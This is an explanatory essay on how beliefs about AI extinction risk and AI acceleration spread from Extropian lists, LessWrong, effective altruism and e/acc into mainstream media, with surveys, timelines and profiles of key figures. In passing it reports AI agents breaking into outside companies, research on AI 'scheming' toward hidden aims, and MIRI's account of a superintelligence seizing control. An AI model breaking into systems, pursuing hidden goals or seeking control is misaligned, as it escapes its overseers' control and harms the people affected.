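# How beliefs about AI risk and AI acceleration spread from online communities to the mainstream media

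## What are the beliefs, and who holds them?

Two beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) that took shape in small online communities now appear regularly in newspapers, parliamentary debates and opinion polls. The first is that AI may soon wipe out humanity or leave humans without control over their future. The second is that AI will do so much good that people should build it as fast as they can. Readers need four terms to follow the argument.

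Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. There is no agreed threshold for "most" and no agreed test, so informed people disagree about whether AGI is years away or already here. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, said it was "five to 10 years" away, Fortune (2026) reported. That May, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier, according to Hale (2026), in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*. Both men were looking at much the same technology, so much of their disagreement is probably about what "AGI" means.

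Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. People who worry about it use "existential risk" to mean a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that researchers who study discrimination and other social harms also apply "existential" to threats against particular people or communities.

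A person's timelines are their estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It falls well short of superintelligence, but people repeating a date for one can easily mistake it for a date for the other.

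### Two questions, four answers

Public argument tends to conflate whether very powerful AI is near with whether it is good to build it fast. The first question requires a forecast. The second depends partly on a forecast of what such a system would do, and partly on values: how much risk a person would accept for how much gain, and whose losses count. Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other, which gives four positions.

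| | Building it fast is dangerous or harmful | Building it fast is welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI is near | Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): an AI that surpasses people will pursue goals of its own, and humanity will not survive the result. | Marc Andreessen, investor: AI gives each person abilities that used to take a team of experts, so more of it means more human flourishing. |
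| Very powerful AI is not near | The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR): the urgent harms are already here, and the communities that suffer them should be able to refuse the systems responsible. | Yann LeCun, computer scientist: language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and the failures people fear are engineering mistakes that better design prevents. |

Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares said in October 2026 that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and he had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. His institute, MIRI, gives the reasoning behind this estimate in a statement that *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev,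 2025) compares with texts from two rival camps. MIRI argues that a system more intelligent than people would seek control and resources to pursue whatever goals it had, and would destroy humanity either on purpose or as a side effect. MIRI accepts that such a system could do great good if its goals matched human interests, but says that nobody knows how to make them match and that the companies are not seriously trying.

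Andreessen held to his view in 2026. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he says the long-term effect of AI will be "overwhelmingly positive". A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he says it will expand human capability rather than replace it. Both claims build on the manifesto he published in 2023, from which Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the line "We believe everything good is downstream of growth." His firm invests in technology companies and profits if they grow. Soares has a book to sell and leads an organisation that exists to warn people. Neither man's interest shows that his argument is wrong, and a reader who discounts one argument because of such an interest has the same reason to discount the other.

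LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Asked about AI agents that had broken into outside companies that summer, he blamed leaky test environments. His "not near" is a claim about method and carries no date. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he argued in Paris in July that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He had made the same case to a full hall in April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He has also raised a reported $1 billion for a company that will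 try another approach, building systems that learn how the physical world behaves. If that approach succeeded quickly, he would belong in the row above "not near".

The remaining cell is the hardest to fill with one name. Oldenburg and Papyshev use DAIR, the institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, to represent critical scholars of AI. They draw on a research philosophy that DAIR published in 2022, which makes this the oldest evidence of the four. DAIR wants technology that answers to marginalised communities, and it wants people to be free to reject a harmful system even when engineers could build it. It doesn't forecast when superintelligence will come, because it regards the question as a distraction. Doubt about extinction still had advocates in 2026. In September, the news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), which made the case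 for alarm, and the editor promised an opposing essay the next day from Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic.

Soares and Andreessen are the two loudest opponents in the table, but they agree on the first question: both think machines will soon surpass people and that little will stay the same afterwards. LeCun and DAIR both reject that premise, though they agree on almost nothing else. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all these camps treat the path of the technology as fixed in advance. That description fits MIRI poorly, since campaigning for an international halt would make little sense if it thought the outcome was settled. The risk and acceleration camps do usually agree that superintelligence is near, although a person can fear it and still expect it to take fifty years. This overlap makes the spread of each belief harder to trace, because a news story about a leap in what AI can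 do supports the part they share, and nobody can tell from the story alone which camp will gain from it.

Many of the people in the top row come from, or write for, three overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and related blogs. Its members value explicit reasoning about uncertain questions and like to put a probability on their answers. Effective altruism is a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them work on risks from AI. It is not always clear who belongs to it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is known to sympathise with its ideas and has attended its events, but denies being an adherent, as Forlini notes. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022, and its members want people to develop AI as fast as possible. Accelerationists have few formal organisations,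 so Oldenburg and Papyshev use one investor's manifesto to represent them all.

### What four cells leave out

Bristow and colleagues were responding to a simpler account than this one, in which people worried about AI fell into two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also wanted to limit the damage AI does attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people. Journalists and participants came to call the two camps "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and these correspond roughly to the left-hand column of the table.

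The paper argues that the camps are caricatures. People in both think technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and they support many of the same policies. They also disagree among themselves about whether intelligence can be measured, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether anyone should release powerful models for all to download. Whole groups, such as e/acc, fit neither description, and the paper cites an essay by Andreessen as an example of a mix of views that neither label covers. These examples are persuasive evidence that mixed positions exist, but they do not show how common those positions are, because Bristow and colleagues surveyed nobody. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every description of what each side has said.

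Four cells describe these beliefs better than two camps, but the same objection applies to them. People differ by degree in how soon they expect advanced AI. When Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, they disagreed mainly about the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). A table would have to place them in different rows, even though both men considered the gap modest and thought that even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

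People also change their beliefs, sometimes within months, so any list of who believes what needs a date beside each name. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the best of them and do without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The largest reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration.

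Many people who fear AI work for the companies that build it, often because they think careful people should be involved. Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their secrets from theft. He has also just joined OpenAI's board, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

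Party politics does not sort the cells either. Bristow and colleagues found people on the left and on the right who take uncontrollable AI seriously, and others on both sides who do not. The reception of Soares's book bears this out. In a LessWrong post for its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, name Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among those who praised it. (So8res is Soares's user name.)

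### Three meanings of "spread"

When writers say that one of these beliefs has spread, they may mean that more people have heard the claim, that more people believe it, or that more people are willing to say it in public. Writers often switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

It is easiest to get people to hear of an idea. Forlini recounts that few members of the general public knew of effective altruism until September 2026, when a viral post by a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher brought the movement into the headlines. Some people will have first seen the name in LeCun's description of the movement as "super toxic". We can conclude only that they had heard of it. Platforms report views, which count how many times a post or video was displayed, not how many people saw it or read it.

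People can come to believe an idea long after they first hear it. The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 had known the case for short timelines for years and had written a good deal of it themselves. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several other changes of mind from that month, after the METR report, and includes a section on the many people the report did not convince. One of those who changed their minds was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that date against his audience in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

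Willingness to speak is what observers most often mistake for belief. Bristow and colleagues warn of pluralistic ignorance, in which everybody keeps quiet about a doubt because each person assumes that nobody else in the community shares it. In a hypothetical laboratory of a hundred people, sixty privately fear the technology but only two say so. A respected colleague then speaks up, and within a month forty people are voicing their fear. An outsider who counted statements would conclude that alarm had grown twentyfold, although nobody had changed their mind.

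People also sometimes say more than they believe. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of existential risk can help a company commercially by making its product sound powerful, attracting investors and recruits, and drawing regulators away from duller questions such as copyright. LeCun disagrees, and told Forlini that such talk from company heads is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither side has measured the effect. People's sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements are. Soares's decade without pension contributions is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than another interview would be, though it doesn't show whether he is right.

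Audience figures and signatures on open letters are evidence of how many people have heard a belief about AI or expressed it publicly. Opinion polls come closest to measuring what people believe, but they record only what respondents are willing to tell a stranger, often about a question they had not considered before.

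## How did worry about superintelligence grow on small forums?

A few enthusiasts were arguing about machine intelligence by email long before pollsters asked the public about AI and extinction. Enough of their messages survive to trace how the arguments, the people and eventually the money moved from one group to the next. Many of the early participants wanted superintelligence to arrive soon.

### From mailing lists to LessWrong

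The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope that technology will free humans from ageing and other biological limits. Their mailing list opened in 1991. Two graduate students started the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, and one of them recalls on the site of the newsletter Roots of Progress that they had no money. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names as subscribers the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong. *A double feature on the Extropians* finds a surprising amount of today's debate about AI and existential risk in the list's archive. Subscribers had agreed to keep their messages private, so the record of the early years is patchy and it is often impossible to say who had an idea first.

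In April 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians in *LIST* that he was starting his own list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The Singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people start to change the world in ways nobody can predict. He reported complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now and that nobody in the discussion had the means to do it. His list would bring poor enthusiasts together with researchers, popularisers and internet tycoons. He would approve each subscriber himself, though he admitted that he would require less dedication from "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Members could discuss how to popularise the Singularity and what to say in an interview, but had to take the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle back to the Extropians.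 The plan to recruit talent, money and publicity therefore predated the fear of superintelligence that it later served.

The Singularity Institute soon followed, in July 2000, according to a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's programme from the same period. It was set up to hasten the development of superintelligence, which it now campaigns to stop under the name MIRI. When four veterans of the Extropians list met online to debate AI, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) described Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who had changed his mind "very radically". He had come to think that a more intelligent machine would not automatically be kinder.

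He set up another list, SL4, in about 2001. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he was often exasperated there by how badly he thought other people reasoned, and he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. By the same account, after working directly on AI safety for a while, he decided to teach reasoning first, until there was a community that could support the research and supply new researchers.

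The lessons began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky wrote mainly with Hanson. They disagreed about the central point. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might leap from modest ability to overwhelming power in a short time, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought a sudden leap by a single system unlikely, so the blog's readers saw a capable opponent challenge the worry. MIRI later published the exchange as a book.

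In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and filled it with his old posts, known as the Sequences. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the site. Some SL4 subscribers followed him there, and other readers came from neighbouring groups. The founder of one such group wrote in *everything-list and the Singularity* that interest in his list's subjects seemed to correlate with interest in the Singularity, and he pointed his members to LessWrong. This was an example of homophily, since the new readers already resembled the old ones when they arrived.

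LessWrong was never large, with a little over 15,000 page views a day at its first peak, between 2011 and 2013. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) recounts that the site's best-known writers then drifted away to their own blogs and organisations, and that by 2016 some users had pronounced it dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka revived it from 2017. Donors kept it going, and by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it nearly $1.5 million, according to the EA Forum.

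### Charity, philosophy and the laboratories

Effective altruism (EA) developed in these years among philosophy students at Oxford and Cambridge. Its early members mostly cared about malaria nets, deworming and other cheap ways to help the poor. In the movement's 2014 survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, more than through any other source.

Ten years later that share had fallen below a tenth, but concern about AI had risen. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that global health and poverty was clearly the leading cause in 2015. By 2024, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority for the movement's resources, compared with 30% for global health, and about 70% ranked each at or near the top. Since few newcomers were arriving from LessWrong by then, EA's own groups and institutions had probably taken over spreading the concern.

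Bostrom took the argument to people who did not read forums. In a 2003 philosophy paper he popularised the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything, including humanity, to make more. It does this out of indifference to people rather than malice. In 2014 Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, which set out the danger at length. LessWrong users had been waiting for it. In the comments on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a series Luke Muehlhauser posted there in 2012, one user mentions a 2011 workshop to discuss the book, and others ask when they can buy it. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the hosts say the book strongly influenced Elon Musk.

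The worry also spread through people who went on to start companies. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these communities and is now one of their harshest critics, says that Legg and Hassabis had a "fairly extensive history" in them before founding DeepMind. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Torres as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic also drew heavily on effective altruism and transhumanism. Transformer, a more sympathetic outlet, agrees about OpenAI. Its article *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found the company.

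There is evidence that some founders of the leading laboratories started them because they already took superintelligence seriously, and warnings about the technology helped draw them to build it. Torres goes further and argues that without these ideas we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. That is hard to accept, because Alan Turing was already describing machines of general ability in 1947, and a company that could automate most office work would have attracted investors whatever its founders had read.

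### From reader to worker

The best evidence on how people joined these communities comes from the communities' own surveys. LessWrong's 2023 census drew 558 responses. The most common route, named by 28.5%, was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. Another 16.3% had followed a link from the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who first became known on LessWrong, and 11.1% came through a friend. Only five people said a favourable news story had brought them to the forum.

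In the census, 38.2% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which gives strangers a common set of examples and terms. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has studied the field since 2022, told Overthink that newcomers to AI safety also share a canon. It includes *Superintelligence*, *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord.

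Voting then shows a newcomer what the community values. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, which affects what other people see and how much weight an author's own votes carry. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, asks would-be members to earn the trust of existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that a job in the field isn't enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A system like this can reward both careful reasoning and agreement, and authors cannot easily tell which one raised their score.

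About 40% of the census respondents had been to at least one LessWrong meetup, and 14% went regularly. For many people, the company seems to matter as much as the ideas. Ahmed recalls acquaintances who wore EA-branded clothes but said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. She thinks people come partly to discuss these ideas without stigma.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours helps people turn this interest into a job. It tells readers to look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and it runs a job board arranged by problem. Its AI listings have included jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. In the 2024 EA survey, 59.2% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. The figure was still 53.2% after analysts excluded everyone whom 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey. Personal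 contact came second at 45%, and 60.9% of highly engaged members named it, compared with 26.5% of the rest.

Recruitment into effective altruism (EA) is partly deliberate. Analysts coded 1,196 descriptions of how people had first heard of EA and found that 31.2% involved active outreach such as advertisements and student groups, 24% involved coming across something that effective altruists had made, and 44.8% involved neither. Some people later apply to fellowships such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. *Now What*, written by an insider, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact, but points out that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research.

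Surveys don't settle whether people join effective altruism already worried about AI or become worried afterwards. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of effective altruists surveyed in 2019 had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. In 2024, highly engaged members still rated AI risk higher than less engaged members did. The community may be changing minds, but the same results could appear if people who find the argument convincing stay and get more involved, while others leave and stop answering surveys.

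Many readers also stop partway along this route. More than four in ten of the LessWrong respondents had never posted even a comment, 60% had never been to a meetup, and fewer than one in six worked in AI or studied it. People who answer a forum's survey are probably more attached to it than its average reader, so the proportion of all readers who complete the route is likely to be even lower.

### Ahmed's study of the "epistemic community"

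Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published the fullest outside account of this world, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

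The project began with the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving to these causes in 2022 through a grant-maker called the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had been meeting people from this circle since her student days at Berkeley, where they were close-knit and marginal, and she wanted to see what sudden wealth would do for them. The team started with the people the fund supported. Some were computer science professors who used the money to pay for a semester off from teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that they regarded it as just another grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it. Bankman-Fried's exchange then collapsed and the fund closed. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew.

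*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnographic study of how members of the community talk, publish and recruit. The study concentrated on four sites.

- Web forums and career advising bring people in and direct them to jobs. Members post research without peer review and build on each other's posts quickly.
- AI forecasting turns a belief about the future into a number or a date, which other people can quote, dispute or plan around.
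- Research papers turn a moral concern into technical problems. The main one is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.
- Prize competitions offer money for work on questions the community cares about, which can attract people who have never read its forums.

Each site supports the others. Someone can discover a forecast on a forum, choose a career because of it, write a paper on the problem it describes and post the paper on the same forum. Ahmed and her colleagues conclude, in the summary Princeton CITP published for a talk by Ahmed, that the community's members have spread so widely through technology companies, universities and policy organisations that they will keep influencing the global debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on the study to warn about monoculture, because the community relies heavily on trust and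 reputation and a fairly small group has a large say in policy. It objects that the study proposes no minimum standards for research, and offers its own code, which would require researchers to document and share their work so that outsiders could challenge it.

The study is good evidence of how the community works, but weaker evidence that the community is unusual, because by design it excludes parallel groups, including the researchers on discrimination and other present-day harms who often oppose the community. Climate scientists and development economists also have canons, conferences and favourite funders. Describing how people came to hold a belief also doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

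The critics were also a small group. The study appeared in a special issue on ideology and power in AI, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had earlier found some of the papers too negative or too general, which the editors saw as pressure not to criticise computer science. They may have been right, but a paper reviewed by fellow contributors has had less scrutiny from people likely to disagree with it.

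Ahmed proposed one test that doesn't depend on who reviews whom. On Overthink in 2024, she wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up, which will be 2027 at the earliest.

### The charge of insularity

An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, criticizes the field, although the publication's main funder also funds that field. The funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. The article describes funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friends and partners in a few districts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It argues that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a handful of ideas can receive most of the money.

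Many young researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm "misguided" and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied grant-makers. Specialists in language processing complain that the newcomers ignore the established conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They fear that scientists worried about AI, most of whom know each other, will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

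People in the field reply that universities could have taken up alignment research earlier but didn't. Until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers who weren't taken seriously at universities set up their own training, funding and publications. People in the field also say that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

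The first reply explains why the field grew up outside universities, but it is now a weaker reason to stay outside them. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. When Krueger asked non-academic researchers in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, they gave three reasons other than exclusion: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

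A different weakness of the argument from speed is that it partly assumes what outsiders would want to question. Someone who expects AGI in two years has good reason to skip a slow review, but that review is one place where a sceptic might have challenged the forecast. The 2024 EA survey hints at the same pattern, since members who gave AI risk a high priority were more likely than others to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. They may be right to reject it, because mainstream experts had ignored a question that many now take seriously. Some insiders still want more outside scrutiny. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, posted on the movement's own forum, argues for academic publishing and for talking to people who disagree.

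### Fifty people?

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer, makes the boldest claim about the forums' influence. In *agi (disambiguation)*, she writes that the entire way we talk about AI, including the jargon, timelines and risk scenarios, is "downstream of 50 people in a hyper-niche subculture", mostly transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists from the Bay Area. She doesn't list the 50 people, so the number is best taken as an impression, but we can still check the broader claim by tracing where the main ideas and terms came from.

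| Idea or term | Early source | Relation to the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth | Samuel Butler, novelist, 1863 | Outside |
| Machines that learn could take over quickly | Alan Turing, mathematician, 1951 | Outside |
| An "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines | I. J. Good, statistician, 1959 | Outside |
| "Human-level AI" | John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, AI researchers | Outside |
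| "AGI" | Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, 2002 | Spread through futurist mailing lists and forums |
| The paperclip maximiser | Nick Bostrom, 2003 | An Extropian writing as an academic |
| "Foom" | Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias | Inside |
| "Transformative AI" | Open Philanthropy | Inside effective altruism |

The lower half of the table supports Sun, as does the fact that the same few people were involved at several stages. Bostrom was on the Extropians list, sponsored LessWrong and wrote the book that reached Musk. Yudkowsky founded the institute and the forum. According to Sun's history, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also endorsed "AGI" in a 2011 paper as the emerging term for "real" AI.

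The upper half counts against her, and some of the best evidence for it comes from inside the community. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophe, and he could easily have credited his colleagues. Instead, he wrote that the ideas had passed "from mind to mind over the course of many decades", and he ended the list at 1993, when the Extropians had barely begun. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes an early warning that thinking machines might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". By 1970 Good had argued that switching off a superintelligence might fail because it would outwit whoever tried, and had proposed an association to study the problem. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had a similar fear by 1960. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that as machines grew more capable, the "catastrophe"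 of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer".

Concern about AI also developed within academic computer science. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016 to study how AI could stay compatible with human interests. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose alarm now carries great weight, made their names in university laboratories. It is hard to establish how much the forums influenced any of them, since the forums' arguments had already appeared in books by the time they spoke up.

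Sun is therefore roughly right about the vocabulary and who carried it into the companies, but wrong if she means that this circle invented the worry. Even the vocabulary did not come only from the Bay Area, since Bostrom worked in Oxford and Legg's company grew in London. The older warnings also suggest that imitation does not fully explain the belief's spread, because Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good had no forum to copy from and wrote when nobody could gain a reputation or a job by worrying about superintelligence.

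## Where did AI accelerationism come from?

In 2022, a few people who disliked Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence took up his earlier hope of hastening its arrival, and called this effective accelerationism (e/acc). It started as a joke among strangers, and about eighteen months later the national press was covering it.

### Late nights on Twitter

The founders met on Twitter Spaces, live audio conversations that other users of the site could join. One regular, Guillaume Verdon, was a physicist at X, Google's secretive research laboratory. He called himself Beff Jezos, after Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and hid his identity until the end of 2023. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a transcript of a later Space, Verdon recalls that in 2021, the second year of the pandemic, the secrecy of his work had left him isolated and the people around him were gloomy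 about the future. He says he had also heard of people in and around effective altruism who became depressed about the future, some of whom killed themselves. He decided to design a culture of optimism that would spread like a virus.

A second regular, known only as Bayeslord, had a more political worry. In 2019 Nick Bostrom had published a paper on how civilisation might survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy. Bayeslord took him to be recommending worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government, according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with Marc Andreessen. Bayeslord admitted he was paraphrasing heavily, and Bostrom's argument depended on such an invention appearing. But Sam Bankman-Fried and others like him were gaining political influence, and Bayeslord thought this kind of government was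 becoming more likely. The accelerationists were therefore reacting to beliefs about AI risk, which they knew from the writing of people who held them.

The group picked the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to tease followers of effective altruism, which was popular at the time. Verdon credits the name to a user he calls Zesty, who had drifted away from Twitter by early 2023. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the first posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three accounts, @zestular, @BasedBeff and @creatine_cycle, took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". On 31 May @zestular, who also wrote as Swarthy, published a newsletter that defined the idea and denied it was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism. Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the fullest early statement of the argument,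 on 10 July.

Few people noticed at first. The posts about e/acc that Know Your Meme collected from that summer and autumn drew around 200 likes each. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 article in The New Atlantis, found a mixture of approval, criticism and confusion in the first reactions. Several users asked what e/acc was. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, called its inventors "absolutely bonkers".

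The "accelerationism" in "effective accelerationism" came from an older tradition. Nick Land, an English philosopher who worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, popularised accelerationism, the idea that people should speed up capitalism and technology rather than restrain them. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land compares modernity to a bomb blast and links it to a collapse in people's room to make decisions. Others adapted the idea for the left. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes the critic Mark Fisher, who wanted to speed up only what capitalism holds back, not everything in it "willy-nilly". By the time e/acc appeared, Twitter already had "left/acc", "right/acc" and "unconditional/acc" camps.

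Jezos and Bayeslord credit Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they borrow his vocabulary of "technocapital", but they are much more cheerful than he is. Andreessen told them that most accelerationists, left or right, want to go faster to break things, whereas he wanted more economic growth. Verdon also distances himself from the neoreactionaries, a movement that drew on Land and wants to replace liberal democracy with something like monarchy. In 2024 he described them as the authoritarian right and his own side as closer to libertarian.

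### Entropy, markets and the "will of the universe"

The argument in the *Notes* begins with physics. Living things take in free energy, which is energy that can still do work, and give most of it off as heat. This raises entropy, loosely a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person is far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. He relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and release more of it. The *Notes* conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

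"Exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. If a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore overwhelmingly more likely to happen than to run backwards, which is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself.

The argument then moves to larger scales. On this view, evolution favours whatever copies itself well, and intelligence helps living things find resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and markets direct them to whichever competitor uses them best.

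The political argument rests on a theorem in genetics by Ronald Fisher. As the *Notes* state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. A regulator who makes everyone do the same thing reduces that variance, so adaptation slows. The *Notes* add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top harms every level below. Verdon's example is Covid, where China adopted a single national policy while the American states tried different ones and, he says, found a good compromise much faster. He gives no measurements, and the official death counts at the time suggested that China had done better.

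The practical conclusion is to let markets determine how new technology is used, and to help civilisation grow. Verdon measures growth by how much energy a civilisation produces and consumes. The *Notes* call this following the "will of the universe", and say that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. They predict that intelligence will leave the human body behind if it is to spread to the stars.

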